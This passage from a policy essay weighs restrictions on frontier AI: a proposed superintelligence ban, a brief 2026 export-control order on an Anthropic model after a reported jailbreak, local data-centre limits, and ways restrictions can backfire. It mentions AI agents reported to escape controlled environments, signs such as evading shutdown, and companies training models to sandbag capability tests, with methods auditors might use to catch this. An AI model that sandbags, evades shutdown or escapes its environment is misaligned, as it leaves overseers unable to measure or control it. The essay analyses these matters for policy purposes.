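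This is much stricter than a limit on release, but it may leave a gap. If "deploy" means offering a model to customers, a company could still use a finished, unreleased model for its own research. The company couldn't train a large successor, but it could use the model to look for cheaper training methods, which would weaken the threshold. The sponsors do have this sort of use in mind. In the announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans and its capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

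The rule against modifying models could hinder safety work. Researchers often retrain a model to study it, for example by giving it a hidden aim and seeing whether colleagues can find it. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to resist a new jailbreak. Interpretability research on unmodified models could continue. In the previous section's formula, the pause would increase T, the length of the delay, but might reduce r, the productivity of safety research. Exemptions for safety research and repairs would solve much of this, but would give companies an incentive to describe other training as safety work.

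The pause has no fixed length. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Setting up a cabinet department can take years, so the pause might be long. But the president nominates cabinet secretaries, so a president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and accept weak rules. Neither condition requires progress in alignment research.

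After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. These rules are fairly close to the system of standards that Carlsmith wants, except that the ban includes no standard for companies to meet. The ban would also require governments to maintain restraint indefinitely, and Carlsmith doubts they could do so for decades.

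Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before they introduced it. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict official might have applied that to models already on sale. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. This is still a wider ban than the word superintelligence suggests, since it includes a system that is only slightly better than people at most things. Its scope also depends greatly on whether officials compare the system with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

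The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so officials would have to look for signs of it. Stan reports that the sponsors' summary of the bill lists a system's ability to change its own functions as one sign. The department would also look for systems that evade shutdown or carry out cyberattacks without permission, and would supervise the removal of those abilities. This part of the bill depends on the kind of evaluation that Barnett, Westover and Sheffield consider unreliable. The compute threshold doesn't depend on such evaluation, but it stops being a barrier once the department starts giving out charters.

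People who recklessly break certain provisions of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so an engineer who ignored warning signs would be in more legal danger than one whose model turned out unexpectedly capable. Companies could lose the assets and intellectual property connected with a violation, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine, by comparison, comes to $365 million a year. The sponsors of the ban say AI companies are investing hundreds of billions, so a company could treat that fine as a cost of business. Dissolution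 would be a stronger deterrent if the company believed a government would really dissolve one of the country's largest employers of AI researchers.

The Act would do more than the June order on each of the three things a person might welcome in a restriction. It would delay every frontier developer in the country, it would set the precedent that AI is dangerous enough to stop, and Congress would have to debate and pass it. But it may never become law. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and neither has passed. Before the midterms, the Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to gain much support.

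The Democratic gains in November improve the bill's prospects only in the next Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and has to be reintroduced. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who joined Casar in introducing the House bill, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1". Even if the next Congress passes the bill, President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

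### The administration's voluntary approach

Trump has shown little sign of changing his mind. In September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant the kind of superintelligence Sanders wants to ban, because in the same speech he renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" makes it sound fake. But he also said he would not stifle AI's growth, so he is unlikely to support a pause on advanced systems of any kind.

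Executive Order 14409 puts the same preference into policy. According to The Standard, it rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump also signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release. In September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

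Voluntary sharing lets officials see a model early without Congress having to agree on anything, and a company may be more open with testers who can't punish it. But a developer can withdraw when a test is going badly, and the least careful developer has the most reason to. The arrangement also gives officials no regular procedure for stopping a model that alarms them, so they have to use some other law, as they did with export controls in June.

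Some Republicans have shown interest in more than this. According to ExecutiveGov, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. But asking for faster oversight is a much weaker position than supporting a pause.

### Why advocates choose different restrictions

Supporters of the Act give different reasons for it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, objected to the gamble itself, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz also called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable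 future", which is weaker than saying it should be permanent. Both employees chose to sign a statement, so their support is little evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

Amodei believes that companies can build very powerful AI safely if they have enough time, so he wants restrictions that a company can satisfy. Anthropic's support for a government power to block unsafe releases fits this view, as does its refusal to pause alone, since a law would also bind its less careful competitors.

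Other company heads have attached similar conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so. Sanders presents these remarks as support for his cause, but an American law would meet only part of either condition. It could bind American competitors, but restricting foreign ones would depend on the international agreements that his bill tells the government to seek.

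The AI Futures Project shares Amodei's interest in pacing but trusts evaluators much less. If Westover and Sheffield's doubts are justified, officials with the power to block unsafe models will often fail to use it when it is most needed. A general limit on the speed of development, such as a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, doesn't require officials to recognise which models are dangerous. But it also holds back harmless models, and someone as optimistic as Amodei has more reason to mind that.

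PauseAI wants to halt frontier development, as do Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, like Barnett's recommendations, is about preparation. It asks for tools to slow AI down later and does not call for a slowdown now. People who disagree about a halt can still agree on much of this preparation.

Supporters of a halt would value the Act mainly for its pause, and might welcome a slow start at the new department. Supporters of Amodei's approach would care more about the charter system that comes afterwards, and would want the department to open soon with rules that a careful company could meet. The permanent ban would trouble them most, because it forbids what they hope companies will eventually build safely.

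Ordinary voters may support some of the same measures for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times cites a poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Someone with those concerns could vote for a moratorium on data centres without having any opinion about extinction. The result doesn't show how many people would support a pause on training or a ban on superintelligence.

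## Restrictions imposed for other reasons, and how advocates reacted

Sanders and Casar want to stop superintelligence because they fear it. The officials behind the June order cited hacking, and the people who voted to limit data centres in November were mostly concerned about electricity, land and local control. Both restrictions still hindered AI companies, so the reactions of existential-risk advocates are the closest thing to a test of the argument's conclusion.

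### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the Center for AI Safety called it significantly more capable than the company's previous releases. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, but with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, the US and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get round these safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Mowshowitz notes that Britain's AI Security Institute did find a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and relied on monitoring to catch anyone who used them.

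At 5:21 on the Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had placed both models under export controls. The company had to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, considers this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

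Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar" who still seemed to speak for the administration, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X, which Mowshowitz took to be the official story. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, apparently Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted Fable back on sale as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. He denied that the order was related to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War.

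An unnamed official gave Axios a different account, according to Transformer. The official said the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. If Sacks is right, the government wanted only a fix, which a quick patch could have provided with hardly any delay. But if the official is right, the government wanted time to prepare for a more capable model, which is much closer to advocates' reason for slowing AI down.

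Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government was concerned about a jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration of the technique being used to find a few minor security holes that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's account was probably true, because the facts would soon come out and lying would be a strange choice. He also wondered what the government was asking for, since engineers could block one particular jailbreak by Monday morning, but no company can promise that nobody will find another.

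In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, using the word in a different sense from alignment researchers.

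These conditions may matter more than the shutdown. Anthropic now has to involve the government in planning its future releases and knows that officials can take a model offline in an evening. This is a loose form of licensing, applied to one company through an exchange of letters. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online, and says it remains unclear what role competitive pressure or an alleged link to China played in the government's reversal.

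### How much the order slowed anything

Few advocates who welcomed the order did so because of the time it gained. Anthropic kept the weights of both models, and the order did not stop it from training another. The order affected research mainly through its rule about employees. Dean Ball remarked that it was plausibly, and accidentally, the first regulation on recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic's foreign staff could no longer use its best models to help build better ones. Mowshowitz named the philosopher Amanda Askell and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among the employees who had lost access to Mythos 5. Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that, unless the policy changed, colleagues on visas would probably lose access to their own company's internal models within a couple of months.

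This probably delayed Anthropic very little. As a rough calculation, suppose 40 per cent of its researchers were foreign nationals and the new models made each of them a quarter more productive than the old ones. Losing the new models for 18 days would then set the company's research back by about a day and a half. Both numbers are guesses, but doubling both still gives less than five days. On the assumptions that gave a reduction in risk of about 0.3 percentage points for a full nineteen-day delay, a delay of a day and a half would reduce risk by about 0.02 points. The effect would have been far larger if the rule about foreign staff had become permanent and spread to other companies, though it would have slowed alignment researchers as much as everyone else.

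Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube channel about the danger of AI, welcomed the order most clearly. "I'm a simple man. I see AI getting paused," he says in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a conversation recorded four days after the order. Later in the conversation, he says he wants a pause that starts today and blocks more capable models for a while, but keeps Fable, Opus and everything else that already exists. The order did nearly the opposite, taking away a finished model while letting work on the next one continue. Shapira knows the two are different, and his reasons for celebrating have little to do with the 18 days.

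### The precedent

Shapira was pleased mainly because nobody could tell him any longer that a government would never act against an AI company. He said people in the technology industry had thought they were untouchable and now knew better. He granted nearly every criticism of the order, but the precedent mattered far more to him. He agreed that officials had carried it out "like a clown show" and with bad motives, had kept changing their explanation, and had given no thought to China or a treaty. He hated that humanity was operating this way and said it was probably time for a new administration.

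Nate Soares made a similar point more cautiously. People had told him that the government would never hinder AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that an export-control directive had now come "out of nowhere" and that a ban on superintelligence could do the same. He rejected the belief that nobody can stop AI, which he called "inevitabilism". He said the hard part would be informing world leaders well enough for them to act sensibly and in time.

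This works as a reply to people who say "never", because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence that a government would keep up the kind of pause Soares wants, which would have to last for years, bind every developer and continue despite the anger of investors and customers. The June order applied to one company, and the government dropped it in less than three weeks. Export controls may also work less well a second time. They cut American customers off from Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were American. A company that checks citizenship could obey the same order and keep selling to Americans, and the June order gave every AI company a reason to build such a check.

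The precedent's effects so far are also hard to identify. Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban less than three months after the order, but Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, so he didn't need the order to persuade him that government could restrain AI. The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements and rules out mandatory licensing. A supporter of the precedent could reply that it will matter in a future crisis, when officials will remember that they have done this before, which may be right but can't be checked yet.

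### The way officials decided

Advocates mostly criticized how the government had acted. Transformer argued that companies now had to assume they needed the administration's permission to release a frontier model, which in effect created a licensing regime, and "the worst version of one". Officials had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. They used a law written for another purpose, after customers had come to depend on the product. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, nobody could tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Transformer still thinks government oversight is probably necessary for truly dangerous models, because private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears.

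Anthropic, which had lost its best product, unsurprisingly took a similar position. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Mowshowitz rejected the order outright. He called Shapira's view a valid conclusion but did not share it. He thought officials had acted out of malice, or had badly misunderstood how jailbreaks and computer security work, or both. He argued that people should assume by default that a bad action has bad results, rather than count on a lucky "bank shot". He thought the order showed the current government's incompetence and was nearly the opposite of wise coordination for safety. Even so, he could imagine it ending well and advised readers to reserve judgement.

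Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to stop posting that he must be celebrating the order, and said he couldn't tell on the first day whether it would turn out good or bad. He wrote that an international treaty to stop all further escalation would definitely be good, but anything short of that was complicated. He disliked that the order was selective and expected someone to overturn it. But he thought it might end the belief that governments would never dare to tell AI companies what to do, and make investors more hesitant to pay for ever-bigger models.

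He was right that the order wouldn't last, though the department that issued it was also the one that withdrew it. But the hope that investors would hold back money depended on the order lasting. If they expect every restriction to disappear within weeks, they have little reason to withhold funding from models that will take a year to build. Yudkowsky said he cared about where things would stand a year later, so by his own standard the outcome can't be judged until June 2027.

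Mowshowitz also quotes a user called Tenobrus, who had mixed views. Tenobrus wanted Fable back and thought Anthropic's safeguards had been good enough. But they said that swift government action of this kind was, in the abstract, "exactly" what they wanted, because it might one day save people from an unaligned, self-improving AI. Still, they did not trust this government to handle it, and they feared what other countries would conclude from it.

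These people's verdicts differ more than their views of the facts. Shapira and Mowshowitz both think the order was incompetent. Shapira also thinks that the default path leads to humans losing control, and that almost nobody in power believes this. So he prefers a government that acts for foolish reasons to one that never acts. Mowshowitz expects a government that acts foolishly now to do so again when the stakes are higher. Neither could have learned from the order alone which expectation is right.

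### The charge that they had asked for this

Many people online told Anthropic and its sympathisers that they had no right to complain. One user replied to Ball that more regulation was "what Anthropic wanted", and that Amodei should be happy that foreigners had lost access, given how much he warns about China. Ball said he had given up answering such arguments.

Sacks's post contains a more serious version of the charge than the one these users made, which is easy to dismiss. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands and that safety must come first. When a partner it trusted reported a hole in the safeguards, the company looked at the evidence, decided that the hole was minor, and kept the product on sale. But a regulated company will nearly always think its own product is safe enough, so a regulator can't do its job if it backs down whenever the company disagrees.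 Advocates of precaution also say that governments should act without waiting for proof of harm, as the government did in June.

Ball replied that regulation is a "high-dimensional space", meaning that someone can support a kind of measure and still oppose particular uses of it. For example, a person who wants health inspectors to be able to close restaurants can, without being inconsistent, object when an inspector closes one on a tip, won't say what he found, and leaves the place next door open although it has the same kitchen. Similarly, Amodei's worry about China doesn't commit him to supporting a foreign-access rule that cuts off British customers and his own staff.

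Such a reply would be too convenient if the people who gave it found fault with every real restriction. One way to check is to see whether they had said beforehand what restrictions they would accept. Anthropic says in its statement that it had already publicly asked for a process set out in law. Transformer lists things that would have made a difference, such as formal tests and thresholds agreed in advance. A future government could meet these standards, and it would then be fair to hold Anthropic and Transformer to what they said.

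But the reply doesn't answer every criticism of Anthropic. Someone can think the order was arbitrary and still think Anthropic should have taken Fable offline for a few days while neutral testers examined the jailbreak. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government gave the company that chance. Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same security holes is a good argument against singling out Fable, but a weaker one for letting the company judge its own case.

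Mowshowitz's post called for a legislative framework and more expertise in government, so that nothing like this would happen again. A commenter replied that politicians will never think as Anthropic does, and that if the US government decides who gets the best AI, "this sort of thing" will happen all the time, under Trump or anyone else. The commenter argued that there are no philosopher kings, only politicians and chief executives about as virtuous as the present ones. On this view, supporting a government power means accepting how real officials will use it, including their mistakes.

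The distinction between kinds and instances doesn't answer the reader's point, because that point is about probabilities. Suppose a government has a general power to block models, and a good use of it lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a bad use raises it. The power is then worth having only if more than half of its uses are good. If a bad use raises the risk only a third as much as a good use lowers it, more than a quarter of the uses must be good. Anyone who thinks the June order was a bad use has some reason to lower their estimate of the share of good uses, though a single case shouldn't change it much.

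Advocates who disliked the June order may have to change what they ask for. It would be odd to condemn the order as arbitrary and keep asking for a broad power to block models with no further safeguards. They might instead want a compute threshold, which leaves officials less room to punish a particular company, or an independent reviewer whose decisions a court can overturn. Both have drawbacks, which the previous section described.

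Opponents of regulation also varied in how consistent they were. Ball says the investor Marc Andreessen called it an existential threat to American AI when President Biden required developers to tell the government about their safety practices, but now called export controls on American models "based", slang for admirable. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who disagrees strongly with Mowshowitz about AI policy, made no such exception. He thought Anthropic had invited controls by increasing pressure for regulation in Washington, but he still called the order "truly outrageous" and said people should judge it on its merits, not as payback.

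### Data centres

Unlike the June order, the limits that American towns have put on data centres do not target one company, and voters or councils adopted most of them openly, through ordinary local procedures. The motives for them also have less to do with existential risk, since hardly any of their supporters mention rogue AI.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to the complete results in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* instead counts 45 measures, of which 33 restrictions had passed by early the next morning and six more were likely to. The figure of 45 is probably wrong or based on a broader definition, since a CNBC report relayed by Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data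 Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) also gives a total of 41. For the whole of 2026, the election website Ballotpedia had found by 4 November that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. The one exception in all these counts is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before large industrial projects were approved.

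Some coverage exaggerated what the winners had achieved. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) mentions only "at least six" outright bans in its text, all local. Voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. One Kansas measure forbids, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. But many of the measures are much milder. Several apply only above a set size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days.

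The ballots were part of wider opposition to data centres. Local opponents disrupted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first four months of the year, according to Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*. In July, the governor of New York imposed a statewide moratorium on new data centres of the largest type.

Voters' stated reasons were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. The case for the ban was based on air quality, drinking water, public health and utility rates,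 according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

There is some evidence that people have reasons beyond those they give in these answers. A poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, found that only a small fraction of people who oppose data centres live near one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) concludes that the buildings have become a stand-in for wider anger about AI. But this anger may have little to do with extinction. The writer Andy Masley points to a survey by the news site Heatmap in which people could explain at any length why they opposed data centres. Very few gave a reason that was recognisably about AI safety.

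### Whether advocates should join in

Masley is very worried about advanced AI, and is best known for correcting false claims about its use of water and energy. He thinks the campaign against data centres is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, though he stresses how unsure he is. He doubts that it delays anything that matters. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere, so the delay could be even shorter. Companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local block that has affected any of them.

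The 25-megawatt caps illustrate his point. If each chip and its cooling draw about two kilowatts, a site under such a cap could hold around 12,500 chips, near the bottom of the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. A cap could therefore keep a large training centre out of a particular town, but the company could build it in another, since it needs mostly power and empty land and many towns have both.

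Multiplying Narayanan's estimate by fifty gives a delay of 10 to 21 days for a year without new data centres anywhere in the country. The true effect may not be a simple multiple, and a longer moratorium would cause more delay. But someone who supports the national moratorium proposed by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez mainly because it would gain time needs either a reason to think the estimate is far too low or a plan to keep the moratorium going for years.

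Masley also describes ways the campaign could do harm. A shortage of data centres makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continues, so the public may know less about what the newest models can do. Many campaigners believe that AI is a useless fraud, which makes it harder to persuade them that it could become dangerously capable. Politicians who have backed a moratorium may feel they have been tough enough on AI and lose interest in regulating the models themselves. And if companies respond by spreading their chips among smaller buildings or moving them abroad, inspectors will find it harder to know who is training which models. That would undo some of the preparation Barnett recommends.

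His other objection is that AI safety advocates already ask people to take strange-sounding claims seriously, so they can't risk spreading statistics they know to be wrong in order to win allies. As far as he knows, none of them do. This is a good reason not to repeat false claims about water, but not to stay out of the campaign, since a person can vote for a limit on data centres and give their own reasons for it.

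Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* complains that Sanders, in his statement on the moratorium, began with the environment and electricity prices, went on to jobs, and came to AI safety last. It takes this as a sign that the bill is really about local construction. But the order may only reflect what he thinks will persuade voters, and his later bill to ban superintelligence strongly suggests that he cares about loss of control. Ocasio-Cortez justified the moratorium by citing "the existential harm AI poses to our society", though she may not have meant extinction. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* quotes the phrase with scorn.

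The case for joining the campaign against data centres rests much more on political benefits than on the hours of delay it might cause. The campaign has won nearly every vote it has fought, in places where no one has ever campaigned about alignment, and its members already distrust AI companies. If advocates helped with its local fights, they could ask for something in return, such as support for reporting rules or for a limit on training. It is uncertain whether campaigners would agree, but Food & Water Watch, a large group and leading opponent of data centres, has moved in that direction by itself. Ten days after the election, it published a call to restrain the technology as well as the buildings. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) cites threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

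Masley says he could be badly wrong if the backlash grows into a national moratorium combined with strict export controls that limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks this combination might be good policy.

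## How a restriction could raise the risk

A limit on data centres that gains a few hours wastes effort but may do little harm. Other restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely than if the government had done nothing. Much of this danger comes from how American companies and officials would respond to the rules, so it would exist even if no other country were building AI, although critics who warn of it often have China in mind.

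### Slowing the wrong developer

People who hope that a careful company will stay ahead have most to fear from a restriction on that company alone. The Effective Altruism Forum post that describes this hope, published about two weeks after Fable 5 went offline, applies the worry to Anthropic. Its author calls the post "low-confidence shower thoughts", says AI governance is outside their expertise, and had one of Anthropic's models check the facts.

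The author believes that Anthropic cares more about safety than its competitors do, and that Mythos 5 had put it clearly ahead of them. The model was also helping to extend that lead by speeding up Anthropic's research. Employees informally guessed that it made them about four times as fast, while a more cautious estimate was 1.55 times. The order took the model away from foreign staff, who made up 30 to 70 per cent of employees by the estimates the author had seen, while competitors kept access to their own best models. The author thought a careful company might have only a few months' lead to use, and that the order had therefore made the world less safe.

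The order probably delayed Anthropic's research by only a few days, so it can't have used up much of the lead. Even if every researcher had lost a model that made them four times as fast and had no replacement for 18 days, the delay would have been 13.5 days. The argument is much stronger against a long-lasting order.

The argument also depends on Anthropic having had a real lead, and the author's evidence for this is mixed. To show that the government had singled Anthropic out, the author cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent on expert hacking tasks and Mythos scored 69. So Anthropic had no clear lead in the ability that worried officials. It may still have been ahead in automating AI research, which matters more for this argument, but no law obliges a company to use such a lead to work on safety.

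The obvious remedy is to restrict every frontier developer at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Officials couldn't use such a rule to punish a company they dislike, but case-by-case risk assessments would give them more room to do so.

However, a rule that applies to every company can still erase the leader's lead. If a government bans training above a fixed level, the leader has to stop there, while a company six months behind can keep going until it catches up. Cutting every company's research computing by the same proportion would come closer to preserving their order, but it would also protect the leader's position if the leader were reckless.

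Courts could restrict developers more unevenly. On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. If the non-profits won everything they asked for, any developer they hadn't sued could catch up with those five, whatever its attitude to safety.

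### Rewards for hiding what a model can do

Anthropic had loudly warned people about Mythos's hacking abilities before the government acted. The forum post suggests that these warnings made the model look uniquely dangerous and helped bring on the order. Other companies may have concluded that it is better to say less.

Any restriction that delays developers after an alarming test result gives them a reason to hide the result or never run the test. The restriction then slows honest companies most. It may also leave officials knowing less than they would have without it, if companies that used to publish their test results stop doing so.

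The AI Futures Project describes several ways a company might cheat. It could train a model to do badly on tests of its ability to do AI research, which researchers call sandbagging. It could describe work on stronger models as safety research. Or it could sell computing power to an outside firm, count the sale as serving customers, and have the firm use that power to generate training data and send the data back.

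The group thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities emerge, and have AI systems search the company's research for signs that someone had taught the model to fail. The auditors would need about as much access as an employee has. The group would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data and protect whistleblowers.

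To discourage companies from disguising other research as safety work, the group would by default make them publish the code and results of everything they did with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used this share to improve its own models would then pay for all the work and give its competitors the benefit. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, and researchers would then learn less from them about the models that matter most. The group would therefore start with a small share, perhaps 5 per cent, let auditors approve exceptions to the publication rule, and raise the share only if it produced useful safety work.

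Penalties matter as much as detection. A company that cares only about money gains from hiding a result if a delay would cost more than the fine multiplied by the chance that auditors catch the company. If the delay would cost $2 billion and auditors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion. The minimum fine in the Risk Evaluation Act, $365 million for a whole year, would be too small to deter this company even if auditors caught every cheat.

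Another of the group's proposals depends less on honest test results. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. They would probably release most models during that wait, which would give outsiders time to find out what the models could do. Auditors would still have to check which models the companies' researchers were using.

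### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a government stops companies from training stronger models, factories will keep making chips and researchers will keep finding more efficient training methods. When the pause ends, companies may be able to immediately train a model far more capable than the last one. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang. The worry is that people would have little time to learn from the models in between, and that the jump could be more dangerous than steady progress.

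The model that Gan uses to study safety research can also be used to estimate the size of the jump. In his scenario, computing power doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of computing power. After a year's pause, a company has four times as much computing power and does research twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability. By his equations, a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month scenario delays the final milestone by only about five months, because the company then reaches it in about eleven months instead of 18.

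Gan finds that this early pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the year, because the company waits with a relatively safe model and then spends less time operating each of the dangerous ones. But a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

But Gan assumes that moving from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous however quickly the company does it. People who worry about an overhang think haste is itself dangerous, and he acknowledges that, if so, a fast catch-up could add risk. They are probably right about haste, because a company that moves quickly has less time to notice problems with one model before it builds the next. It is unclear whether the added risk would outweigh the five points gained.

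A LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, concludes that sudden jumps to catch up after an interruption are uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after an interruption, but only briefly, and few people were putting much effort into them. Something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the fleets of the other great powers. These comparisons with AI are imperfect because, during a pause on training, companies would keep buying better chips to serve their existing customers and could use those chips for training as soon as the law allowed.

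How the pause ends could matter more than how long it lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a ceiling on training might disappear suddenly because it expires on a set date, a condition for lifting it is met, or the government changes its mind. If companies know the date in advance, they have time to buy chips, generate training data and plan the first big run. Relaxing the limit gradually would be safer. In Gan's scenario, if a year's pause starts immediately and a company spends it on safety, then resumes at the original pace, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If the company instead resumes as fast as its larger stock of chips allows, the chance is 20 per cent, although that pause also starts six weeks later.

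Governments could also limit the build-up itself. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers both chips and research into better methods, because limiting only one would let AI improve through the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that as computing power grows, countries have less time to respond if one of them secretly breaks a pause, so limiting chips would also help preserve that time.

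A limit on chips would make AI scarcer for everyone, including alignment researchers, because the chips that train models also run them for customers and are used for safety experiments. To enforce it, officials would need to know where the chips are and what their owners are doing with them. To limit methods too, they would have to decide which research people may do and publish.

### Power over computing

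A specialist in AI computing, who says they played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that such controls could themselves cause a catastrophe. The specialist objects to the choice advocates often present, between a large risk of extinction and a slowdown that only delays humanity a little, because the harm a slowdown does depends on how governments bring it about.

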